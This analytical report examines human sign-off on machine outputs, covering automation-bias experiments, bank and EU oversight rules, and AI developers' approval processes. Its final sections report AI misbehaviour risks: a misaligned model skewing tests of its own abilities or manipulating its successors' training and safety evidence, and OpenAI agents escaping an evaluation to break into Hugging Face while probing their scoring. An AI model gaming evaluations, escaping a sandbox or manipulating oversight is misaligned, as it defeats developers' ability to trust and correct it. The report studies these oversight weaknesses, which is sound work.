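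Unnamed sources told Reuters in June that AI had become part of every bank examination, and in October that examiners were asking who approves an AI agent's actions, whether the bank can audit them afterwards and how it would shut the agent down (Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, 2026). Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argued in September that examiners already had some of the tools they needed (Harker, *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, 2026).

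On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued a framework for its examiners to use when they look at generative and agentic AI. It sets no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. The framework ranks each use of AI in one of four tiers, mainly by what could go wrong and how far the system acts alone. In an OCC example cited in Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), a simple rule-following agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The April guidance excludes simple rule-based software from its definition of a model, regardless of how much damage the software could do.

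The OCC's framework comes close to the lesson from JPMorgan. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), examiners consider whether the people overseeing a system in high-consequence uses have enough information, authority and "practical ability to intervene". They also consider whether a single validation before launch is enough for a system whose behaviour changes whenever its vendor updates it. The OCC acknowledges that it used AI to help prepare the framework but, as far as the published accounts show, has not disclosed who checked the result.

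The framework applies only to banks the OCC supervises, and it comes while regulators are loosening other controls. The banking agencies have proposed replacing their 2023 guidance on vendors and other third parties, and breaking the new version would again not lead to supervisory action by itself, according to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance*. The agencies extended the comment period on 13 November. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, has urged regulators to scrap recent limits on supervisory criticism, warning that they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI risks (Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). Those limits cover much more than models, but they affect what an examiner can do after finding that nobody at a bank can reject a model.

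### A named senior manager in Britain

British supervisors expect each bank to identify a senior manager with overall responsibility for its system of controlling model risk, whereas the 2011 US guidance gives that responsibility to the board. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out this expectation in supervisory statement SS1/23, which was published in 2023 and took effect in May 2024. The statement covers banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. Much of its content resembles the 2011 US guidance, including independent validation and effective challenge. Its definition of a model allows for outputs that are not numbers, so it can apply to a language model more easily than either US text.

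The name matters because of the Senior Managers Regime, which Parliament created after the 2008 financial crisis and which has applied to banks since 2016. Regulators must approve each senior manager, and a written statement sets out the manager's responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, regulators can penalise the manager personally, but only if they show that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. In 2025 the government and the regulators consulted on simplifying the regime.

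The manager named for model risk will not have tested the mortgage model, which may be one of thousands at a large bank. She answers for whether the bank knows what models it has, whether its validators are good enough and whether anyone overruled them. Her position is similar to that of Europe's Qualified Person. The owners and validators of each model keep their own duties. Because she could lose money and her career over a bad model, she has a reason to support a validator who wants to reject it. She might equally respond by demanding more paperwork to protect herself.

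Regulators have penalised few senior managers, so there is little evidence about how much the threat of a penalty changes behaviour. One case involved a supplier's technology, though not a model. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system run by a sister company, and many customers could not use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank 48.65 million pounds. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, 81,620 pounds. It found that he had not made sure TSB obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready to run the system while the bank could still have postponed the move.

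## What experiments show about people who sign off a machine's result

Regulators fined Carlos Abarca over one large decision, but most people who sign off a machine's work make many small ones. They decide whether to accept the result in front of them, sometimes hundreds of times a week. Since the 1990s, psychologists have been measuring how well people do this.

### One signature, two kinds of check

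Suppose 100 parts in a brake lot are cracked, the program marks 90 of them, and the factory now asks the engineer to look at every part. If she inspects the unmarked parts as though the program did not exist, she finds 8 of the 10 cracked parts it missed. If she relies on the program and only glances at them, because unmarked parts are almost always sound, she finds 2.

| | Program alone | Engineer leans on it | Engineer looks afresh |
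|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked parts the program marks | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Further cracked parts the engineer finds | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Cracked parts that reach the car maker | 10 | 8 | 2 |

The inspector signs the same form whether she judges the parts herself or leans on the program, so nobody can tell from it whether 2 cracked parts left the factory or 8. If she leans on the program, her check adds little, since the program alone would have let 10 through. Yet the company could truthfully tell a regulator that a person had looked at every part.

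The figure of 8 assumes that the cracks the program misses are no harder to see than other cracks. If hairline cracks are hard for both the camera and the engineer to see, even a careful engineer will find fewer. The factory could test whether its engineer checks independently by mixing 20 cracked parts that the program has passed in with sound ones. An engineer who does should find about 16 of the cracked parts, and one who relies on the program about 4.

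### Inspecting after a robot

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested an arrangement very close to the one in this report. They asked 42 students to find scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults in 320 images of circuit boards. One group worked alone. The other group received images that a robot arm had supposedly inspected first, with red marks around the faults. The robot was a prop, and the researchers had placed the marks themselves. They marked every defect correctly in the first 240 images but left 5 of the 24 defects in the last 80 unmarked.

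Students who worked alone found an average of 4.2 of those 5 defects, and students who followed the robot found 3.3. If the brake engineer performed like these students, she would let through about 1.5 of the 10 parts the program missed when she worked alone, and 3.4 when she followed the program. The difference is smaller than in the invented example, but the number of escaped parts still more than doubles.

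The images appeared blurred except where a student moved a small sharp window over them, so the researchers could record how much of each board a student looked at and for how long. Both groups uncovered about 90 per cent of each image, and by the end both took about 11 seconds per image. Both also said they had tried hard and felt responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues infer that students who followed the robot looked at the same places with less attention. A log of how long an engineer spent and which parts she viewed may therefore add little to her signature, since in this experiment it would have looked the same for both groups.

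The evidence is weaker than it looks from the averages. The paper reports a probability of 0.029 that a difference this large would arise by chance, apparently from a one-sided test. A two-sided test on the same figures would give about 0.07. A one-sided test is defensible because the researchers predicted the direction in advance, but with only five defects and 42 people, chance could have strongly affected the result.

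Factory inspectors differ from these students in ways that could change the result in either direction. They have more experience and more to lose. But they also work whole shifts rather than 90 minutes and see far fewer defects, so they have longer to conclude that checking a reliable tool's results is pointless.

Research on pairs of human inspectors suggests that a better tool might make the second check worse. According to *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, earlier studies found that second inspectors did not slacken when the first was only moderately reliable, and sometimes worked harder to make up for a poor partner. In an experiment that Cymek and colleagues cite, people checking chemical products after a nearly faultless colleague checked less and less often. If the same happens with tools, the factory could buy a program that marks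 95 of the 100 cracked parts and still ship 2, because its engineer's catch rate has fallen from 80 to 60 per cent.

### Whether having to answer makes people check

Other experiments used a simulated cockpit. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes 80 students who used a joystick to keep a target centred while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, and told them which button to press. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce 6 and gave a wrong instruction on 6 others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

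Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 events it did not announce, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed 3.9 of its 6 wrong instructions. They still responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. The aid improved the total but made people worse at catching its mistakes, and catching those mistakes is the reason for having a person sign.

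In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka tested remedies that most quality departments would recognise. Some students shared the duty to monitor with a partner, some had orders to verify every instruction, and some saw the word "Verify" beside each instruction. None of these remedies reduced the number of wrong instructions students followed or the number of events they missed when the aid failed to announce them. A short explanation of how people over-rely on such aids reduced the wrong instructions followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of 6, but it did not help students notice unannounced events. The partners also had 75 multiplication problems to do, so they resembled a second signer who has other work.

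Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, tested whether students make fewer errors with an automated aid when they expect to explain themselves afterwards. Students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, missed fewer problems that the aid failed to flag and followed its wrong advice less often. This is the best experimental support for the view that accountability makes people more careful with machines, and it suggests that what they answer for matters. For example, an engineer whose manager asks only how many lots she cleared has a reason to accept the program's results without checking them.

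The effect of accountability was harder to produce in professionals. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported parallel experiments in which students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But a fuller account of the pilot experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues adds that telling pilots they were accountable made no significant difference to their performance. The link appeared only when the researchers later grouped the pilots by how accountable they said they felt. Careful pilots may be the ones who feel accountable, in which case making pilots feel accountable would not make them more careful.

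A hiring experiment had a similar result. In *Check the box!*, participants used an AI system to assess job candidates. Those reminded of their responsibility for the decision clicked on detailed information 14.5 times on average, compared with 12.5 times in the control group and 22 times among those warned that the system made errors. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* summarizes the study as showing that stressing responsibility did not help.

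Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, also points out that in the accountability experiments the researcher was in the room acting as an authority figure, and that the sessions were short, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts. Wilkins tried a version without the authority figure, in which 20 people expected an interview after a computer game and 20 believed that nobody was collecting their data. The groups differed on 3 of 11 measures, and those 3 were about scores and sharing resources with an automated partner. They did not differ significantly in how ready they felt to justify their decisions, which was the measure of accountability.

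These studies give little reason to expect that printing "I accept responsibility for this release" above the signature will do much to improve checking. An engineer probably has more reason to check if she knows that someone will pick a few of her releases each month and ask how she examined them. None of these experiments tested that arrangement over months.

### Doctors with wrong advice from a language model

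Many quality staff now review documents, which are more complex than gauges and circuit boards. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) used material closer to these documents in a randomised trial, reported in the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors saw only correct recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

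Doctors given correct advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those given partly wrong advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval about 7 to 21). Both groups had correct advice on three of the six cases, so most of the gap presumably arose on the other three, where it would be roughly twice as large.

The trial had no group that worked without AI, which limits what it can show about automation bias. A right diagnosis from the AI helps a doctor, while a doctor who receives a wrong one goes without that help and may also be misled. The gap between the two groups combines both effects, so we cannot tell how many of the misled doctors would have found the answer on their own.

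A tool that is usually right can reduce errors overall even if people sometimes accept its mistakes. BrainFacts describes a study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. With AI, their accuracy rose from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent, so mistakes fell from about 13 in 100 readings to fewer than 4. Almost half of the remaining mistakes came from automation bias.

Of these studies, the Pakistani trial is closest to the situation of a quality reviewer who receives a well-written investigation report with the wrong root cause. The doctors were qualified and knew that the model could be wrong, but they still did worse when it was. So bad text can get past qualified people as well as people who, like the Purolea owner, don't know the drug rules. But the doctors were diagnosing invented patients under time pressure, and a reviewer who can put a report aside and telephone the laboratory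 has a better chance of catching the error.

The trial also lasted little more than an hour. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, a researcher's commentary in Tech Policy Press, reports that people who used systems that gave direct answers relied on them more over time and then missed even obvious errors. If so, a reviewer may catch fewer errors in her second year with a tool than in her first week.

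### How jurors judge a missed warning

After an accident, outsiders will judge the signer, and they will know what the tool had shown her. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors. Each read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing a brain bleed or lung cancer on a scan. The researchers varied what the jurors learned about an AI system that had examined the same scan, and counted how many sided with the patient.

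| What jurors learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also found nothing | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also found nothing, and how rarely it misses | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged the problem | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged the problem, and how often it raises false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Jurors blamed the radiologist more when the AI had flagged the problem the radiologist missed. When the AI had missed it too, they were about as likely to blame the radiologist as when there was no AI. Jurors who were told the AI's error rates blamed the radiologist less in every comparison, though the difference was much smaller in the lung cancer case.

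In the brake factory, this would give the engineer a strong reason to scrap every part the program marks, because overriding a mark that proves right looks terrible afterwards. She would have much less reason to search the unmarked parts, where the program's dangerous mistakes are. The figures also give the factory a reason to record how often the program's marks are false. An outsider who knows that 210 of every 300 marked parts are sound can better understand why she once overrode a correct mark.

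The study transfers only loosely to quality work. The participants read short summaries, without a judge's instructions or other jurors to deliberate with. A radiologist personally reads the scan, whereas a quality engineer may never see the part. The injured driver will also usually sue the company. The participants judged only one person, so the study doesn't show whether they would have blamed the hospital that chose the AI if given the option.

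### What the EU AI Act expects of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the maker must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, notice malfunctions, disregard or override its answer, and stop it. The article also names automation bias as something they should remain aware of. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

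No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. A radiotherapy planning program with AI in it would probably fall under the later date. Article 14 probably wouldn't apply to the camera program at the brake factory, because the program inspects a product without becoming part of it.

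The experiments support some of these requirements better than others. Authority to override and a real means of stopping the system matter, as the Patriot crews found. Knowing about automation bias helped Skitka's students resist wrong instructions but did not help them notice what the aid had left out. To help people interpret output, companies often add displays that explain the tool's reasoning. *Transparent systems, opaque results* tested this approach in a program that recommended a manoeuvre to the left or the right. The extra information did not help. People who had it followed the program's wrong recommendations 60.6 per cent of the time, compared with 51.3 per cent for people without it, though the difference could be chance.

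Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. With some exceptions for the police and border authorities, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Separate confirmation matters because Skitka's pairs did no better than people working alone. Two people who both start from the system's answer may both accept its mistake. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, participants' accuracy fell by 31 to 45 per cent between their initial and final answers when the system was wrong. Most failed to overturn its errors, although it made only two in each condition.

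Ben Green of the University of Michigan had already criticised rules of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 such policies. He objected that people are mostly unable to do the overseeing that the policies ask of them. He also objected that the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable, because an agency can point to the human in the loop, and that they shift blame from the agency's leaders and the vendor to front-line staff. The second objection is close to Elish's, but Green directs it at lawmakers.

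Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using it at all and show evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public and its representatives would then review that justification. Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively, but it sets no minimum share of errors that they must catch. Under Green's rule, a factory would have to produce a figure like the 16 out of 20 hidden parts before anyone relied on the engineer's signature. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, similarly looks for causes of automation bias in the technical design and the organisation as well as in the user.

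Skitka's aid and the knee-scan AI both improved results overall, and Green's standard would allow such tools if the agency compared the entire new arrangement with the old one. It does not let an agency justify a weak tool by the presence of a person whom nobody has tested.

### Writing down what the signer understands

A catch rate suits work with many similar items, but many safety decisions, such as approving a new tool or a reactor modification, are made only once, so there is nothing to count. Robin Bloomfield (2026), of City St George's, University of London, proposes in *Understanding* that people who make such decisions should set out what they understand and let others challenge it. He works on assurance cases, which are documented arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. He fears that automation will produce more of these documents while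 fewer people understand them.

His worry rests partly on the illusion of explanatory depth: people believe they understand a complicated thing until someone asks them to explain it step by step. A reviewer may therefore sign in good faith that she understands a fluent report and learn only at the inquiry that she did not.

Bloomfield borrows his idea of understanding from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. For Elgin, understanding something means being able to reason from it, explain it and act on it. An account of the subject may contain false but helpful simplifications, provided people know what those are for. The account must be coherent, connect to real-world evidence and stay open to revision. Bloomfield also cites Hannah Arendt's warning that people tend to force unprecedented events into familiar categories.

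He proposes two documents. An Understanding Basis gives evidence and arguments that the available understanding is good enough for one decision. It lists the assumptions, the simplifications, the remaining doubts and what would overturn the conclusion. A Personal Understanding Statement records what one participant understands and why that is enough for their role.

For the brake factory, the Basis might state that the supplier tested the program on photographs of outer faces, that the program missed one crack in ten, and that it has no information about furnace temperature. It might treat all cracks as equally dangerous, a false but simple assumption, and explain why that is acceptable. In her statement, the engineer would record in her own words which cracks she expects to get through and what would make her stop a shipment. In Panama, a physicist who had to explain why the new way of tracing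 blocks gave correct doses could have pointed only to the diagram, and might then have noticed that the dose check was missing.

A written statement is easy to fake, and a language model could draft a convincing one in seconds. Bloomfield warns of automation that "industrializes persuasive paperwork" and proposes testing reviewers rather than relying on forms. A company could give reviewers a plausible but flawed output and see whether they object, ask them to retell a formal argument as a plain story, or take the tool away and ask them to defend the conclusion. He also wants "designed friction", meaning pauses and questions that stop reviewers from clicking through. Skitka's "Verify" label was a very weak form of friction and had no effect, so the questions would need to require an answer.

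Real understanding would not solve the problem of attention. The circuit-board students had passed a test on every type of defect before they started, yet they still missed more faults when they worked after the robot. An Understanding Basis therefore suits the person who approves the program better than the person who checks thousands of its results. Bloomfield calls the work preliminary and has not yet tried it on real decisions. He also leaves open how the new documents would relate to existing safety cases, so they could become extra paperwork to sign.

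### Who goes first, the person or the tool

The safety engineer Umair Siddique argues in *The Competence Shadow* (2026) that the order of work matters more than the quality of the tool. The paper considers hazard analysis, in which engineers list, before a product goes into use, the ways it could injure people. In one example, an AI trained on general robotics analyzes a care robot. It might list mechanical failures and collisions but leave out how a resident with dementia could react to the robot. An engineer who starts from that list will check the collisions and may never think of the resident. Siddique uses the term "competence shadow" for this narrowing of what the engineer considers.

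The paper names four causes. The tool's list influences what the engineer counts as a hazard. Checking the list takes time she could have spent looking for other hazards. She doubts a hazard that she found and the tool did not. And managers who see a draft appear in minutes cut the time for the whole analysis.

The model behind the paper extends the brake-part arithmetic. If the tool finds a share *A* of the hazards, a person working alone would find a share *H*, and she keeps a fraction *s* of that ability when she starts from the tool's output, then together they find

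*A* + (1 − *A*) × *s* × *H*

At the brake factory, the program's *A* is 0.9 and the engineer's *H* is 0.8. An engineer who looks afresh has *s* = 1, which gives 98 parts out of 100, and one who relies on the program has *s* = 0.25, which gives 92. Siddique assumes a weaker tool, with *A* = 0.65, and a better analyst, with *H* = 0.85. The four causes multiply *s* by 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6, which reduces it to about 0.10. The tool and analyst together then find 68 per cent of the hazards, while the analyst alone would have found 85 per cent.

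| Arrangement | Share of hazards found, on Siddique's assumptions |
|---|---|
| The analyst works without AI | 85% |
| The AI drafts and one analyst reviews | 68% |
| Three analysts and the AI work separately, then combine their lists | 88% |
| The analyst does the analysis and the AI only formats and cross-references | 84% |
| The analyst goes first and the AI then looks for gaps | 90% |

These percentages are calculations, and nobody measured the four factors in safety work. Siddique calls them illustrative and asks for experiments to replace them. The closest measurements show a much milder effect. Dividing the catch rate of students who followed the robot by that of students who worked alone gives *s* of about 0.78, and the same calculation for Skitka's unannounced events gives about 0.61. With these values and Siddique's other figures, an analyst reviewing an AI draft would find between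 83 and 88 per cent of the hazards, about as many as she would alone. The draft is clearly harmful only if *s* falls below about two thirds.

*s* may well be lower in hazard analysis than in inspection, because an analyst must think of hazards that appear nowhere on the page, whereas an inspector can see the whole circuit board. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. But an *s* of 0.10 assumes that a trained engineer loses nine tenths of her ability by reading a draft first, which is hard to believe without evidence.

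The comparison between arrangements is also uneven, because the 88 per cent comes from three analysts and the 68 per cent from one. If three people reviewed the AI's draft, the paper's formula would give about 73 per cent. When three analysts work separately, removing the AI changes the result by less than half a percentage point, so nearly all the benefit comes from the two extra analysts. Siddique also states that an AI must find at least 74 per cent of hazards before one analyst can safely review its drafts, but the formula gives about 84 per cent on the same assumptions, which strengthens the argument against starting from the draft.

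Letting the analyst go first is the cheapest arrangement that improves on her working without AI, and Stein's proposal for nuclear reviewers uses the same order. The 90 per cent result depends on the analyst still getting her full time. If she had 15 per cent less time and found proportionately fewer hazards, the result would fall to about 81 per cent, below what she would have managed without AI. Going first also doesn't stop her from changing a right answer afterwards, as the face-matching participants did. The company should therefore keep her first list, so that anyone can check which hazards she dropped after reading the tool's.

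Siddique wants regulators to qualify the whole workflow, including the people and the tool, whereas existing standards qualify only the tool. This would change practice in aviation, where an engineer's review can replace tool qualification and nobody has to measure how many errors she catches.

A company could run a small version of the missing experiment itself. It could take an old product whose dangerous faults are now known, give one group of engineers only the design and another group the design plus an AI draft that leaves out some of the faults, and count how many of the faults each group finds. The results would apply only to that tool, those engineers and that kind of product, so the company would need to repeat the test when any of them changed.

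## AI developers: safety decisions about models, made with help from models

An engineer who starts from an AI's list of hazards may miss whatever the list leaves out. Staff at AI companies examine their product, an AI model, with help from other models and sometimes from the model under test. The largest developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have to decide whether to train a model further, let their staff use it, or release it to the public. A wrong decision could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's computers, so these are safety decisions in the same sense as deciding whether to release a drug batch.

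### Who may approve a model

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company describes as voluntary, specialists inside the company write a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve the report and decide on any training or release plans that depend on it.

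The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose outside members elect most of the board, normally receive the report after the officers have approved it. They must approve it only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk other developers already create. Until February 2026, the policy committed Anthropic to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. The company now argues that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace of AI development. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, points out that the reports let Anthropic signal that risk across the industry is unacceptably high even when it decides to proceed.

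In a US drug company, the chief executive cannot overrule the quality unit and release a batch it has rejected. At Anthropic, the chief executive, who also answers for sales, is one of the two approvers. The company's policy does not require the other approver to be independent of model development, and in 2024 Anthropic gave that post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. According to Anthropic's *Announcements*, the company released its most capable models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November 2026 and began presenting its planned share offering to investors the next day. There is no evidence that the offering influenced the release, but companies separate the quality function from production to protect the approver from this kind of pressure.

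The Trust is further from that pressure. Its members hold no shares in the company, according to Anthropic (2026). NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that they can remove the directors they elect, who hold a majority of the board's seats, but cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. In Bovens's terms, the Trust is a forum that can impose consequences, though it usually hears decisions explained only after they are made.

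Other people can object to the decision but cannot block it. At least 200 employees see the full Risk Report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, including to an executive who does not work under the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic has to commission an outside review only when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out too much for outside researchers to judge it. The Trust can also ask for a review, and it has to approve the reviewers. The reviewers receive the report after the officers have approved it and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism normally arrives too late to change the first decision. Anthropic hopes to move this review earlier.

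Outside criticism has begun to appear. The blogger thezvi reported in October, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had questioned the method of a Risk Report while agreeing that the risk was low. A separate outside party checks each year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. Quality assurance staff do a similar job for aircraft software, but aviation also has an authority that can reject the product.

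Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group may advise releasing a model, testing it further or strengthening its safeguards, and "OpenAI Leadership" makes the final decision. In the framework, leadership means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. According to Peters, in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*, the committee gained the authority in 2024 to delay launches.

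The advisory group therefore has less power than a drug company's quality unit and is closer to the validators at JPMorgan, whose objections mattered only if somebody more senior acted on them. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as it stood in 2025, made corporate bodies such as its AGI Safety Council responsible for approval and named no individual officer. If a Google model caused harm, a forum would first have to find out which members of which council had approved it.

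OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet its legal duties, commits it to recording why a model's remaining risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would fail. This record is more useful to a forum than a signature, because investigators could compare the stated conditions with what happened. It resembles the statement of understanding that Bloomfield proposes, although OpenAI doesn't require any one person to show that they understand it.

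### Where models supply the evidence

Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report published with the model in February 2026, that staff had used the model itself, under time pressure, to repair the software that tested it and to analyse the results. Anthropic warned that a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could influence the measurement of its own abilities in this way. The brake factory would be in a similar position if its inspection program had rewritten the test that the factory used to approve the program.

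Models also do much of the reading, because testers collect far more conversations than people could go through. In Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic released in 2025, one model plays the user and holds long conversations with the model under test, a second model scores the transcripts, and people read those that score worst. This is the same screening arrangement as in the brake factory. If the scoring model rates a dangerous conversation as harmless, probably no person will read it.

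In security testing, a model's findings are easier to trust. Anthropic protects its models with classifiers, programs that block requests for help with biological weapons, and it pays bounties to outsiders who find ways around them. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that would find at least as much as all these outsiders combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company built an automated system, compared it with the bounties it ran between April and September, and judged the goal met in October.

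Anyone can confirm a weakness that such a system reports by trying it, so it doesn't matter much that a model found it. A report of no weaknesses is much weaker evidence, since the system may not have looked in the right places. The bounties paid to outsiders showed what the system missed, and Anthropic would lose that information if it stopped paying them. The company also judged for itself whether it had met the goal.

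Developers also use models to measure their own progress. Anthropic's strictest commitments apply once its models can replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or once automation has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. Deciding whether a model has reached such a threshold depends heavily on opinion. To assess Claude Opus 4.6 against a lower threshold, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could replace a junior researcher within three months. Anthropic (2026) admitted in its policy changelog that such assessments were "more subjective than we would like".

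In September Anthropic published an estimate that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. The company disclosed that its own models had made the ratings. The figure could still be right, and a model may well apply a definition of "leading" more consistently than 16 researchers would. But to tell whether the model overstates or understates its own contribution, Anthropic would need people to rate a sample without seeing the model's answers.

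In its policy, Anthropic warns that models widely used inside an AI company could manipulate how it trains their successors and the evidence it uses to assess the successors' safety. Once models do most of the research behind a risk assessment, Anthropic wants analysts to consider that much of the key evidence may be suspect. Its planned checks include complete logs of important development work, code reviews, limits on what any one model can access, and deliberate attempts to fool its own auditing methods. But it intends to use AI to search the logs, so people would still depend on a model to identify what they should read.

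In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a security evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR investigated and concluded in August that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation scored them. A test result is less reliable if the model under test can reach the scoring system, no matter who signs the report.

### Whether one model can check another

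A second model is an independent check on the first only if the two tend to miss different things. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives a way to measure this for software that models write, attack and defend, and the same reasoning applies to a model that grades another model's behaviour.

In a hypothetical example, a developer gives a new model 1,000 tasks, half ordinary and half hard to judge, and a second model grades the answers.

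| | Ordinary tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Dangerous answers | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Share of these the grader misses | 2% | 18% | 16.4% |
| Dangerous answers that get through | 0.2 | 16.2 | 16.4 |

If the developer tested the grader separately, on dangerous answers spread evenly over ordinary and hard tasks, it would find that the grader misses 10 per cent. It might then expect 10 of the 100 dangerous answers to get through, but the real number is about 16, because both models do badly on the same tasks. In Ghanem's notation, *b* is the chance that the first model produces a flaw in a given situation and *t* is the chance that the second one misses it. The share of all situations in which a flaw gets through is

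average of *b* × average of *t* + covariance of *b* and *t*

The covariance is positive when the two chances rise and fall together. In the example, the first part is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, and the covariance adds 0.64 per cent, so the actual rate is 1.64 per cent. Ghanem divides this by the 1 per cent expected if the failures were independent, which gives a ratio of 1.64. A ratio of 1 would mean that the grader's failures are unrelated to the first model's.

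Some of this happens with people too, because some cases are hard for everyone. The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that 27 separately written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Models that share training data have a further problem, because a model grading another's work is likely to have learned the same errors and so fail to flag them. Ghanem also cites research in which language models recognised their own writing and scored it more favourably than people did.

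Using a grader from another company helps only partly, since companies train on much of the same public text. Ghanem reviews two experiments, both preprints, in which models wrote programs to the same specification. In one, taking the majority answer of three programs cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In the other, a majority of five programs achieved less than half of the improvement that independent failures would have given. Both experiments measured code, not safety judgements, and nobody has yet measured the ratio across models that build, defend and test the same system. Ghanem also cites work finding that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If that continues, a second model will help developers less as they come to rely on it more.

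A model's check on another model is usually worth having, but a company should not count it as independent until it has measured how much their failures overlap. It can measure this by mixing dangerous answers from other sources, such as human testers, with those from the model being checked, and comparing how often the grader misses each kind. The brake factory's hidden cracked parts served the same purpose. The company would have to repeat the comparison whenever either model changed.

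Conventional software does not share a model's blind spots. If an agent's network log is complete, a simple program can compare it with the list of sites the agent was allowed to visit and find every visit outside the list. But the program cannot judge whether the list was sensible, and neither can a grading model that receives the list as its instructions. Ghanem concludes that people must continue to decide what a system ought to do, answer for it and have the power to stop it. He adds that a person who reads the machine's verdict first is no longer an independent check, which fits the results of Skitka's and Cymek's experiments.

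### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. In August it had told Axios (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in the earlier GPT-6 Astra, and it paused internal work that did not meet tighter security rules. Later that month it held back its largest planned training run and began rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It released GPT-6 Astra in September.

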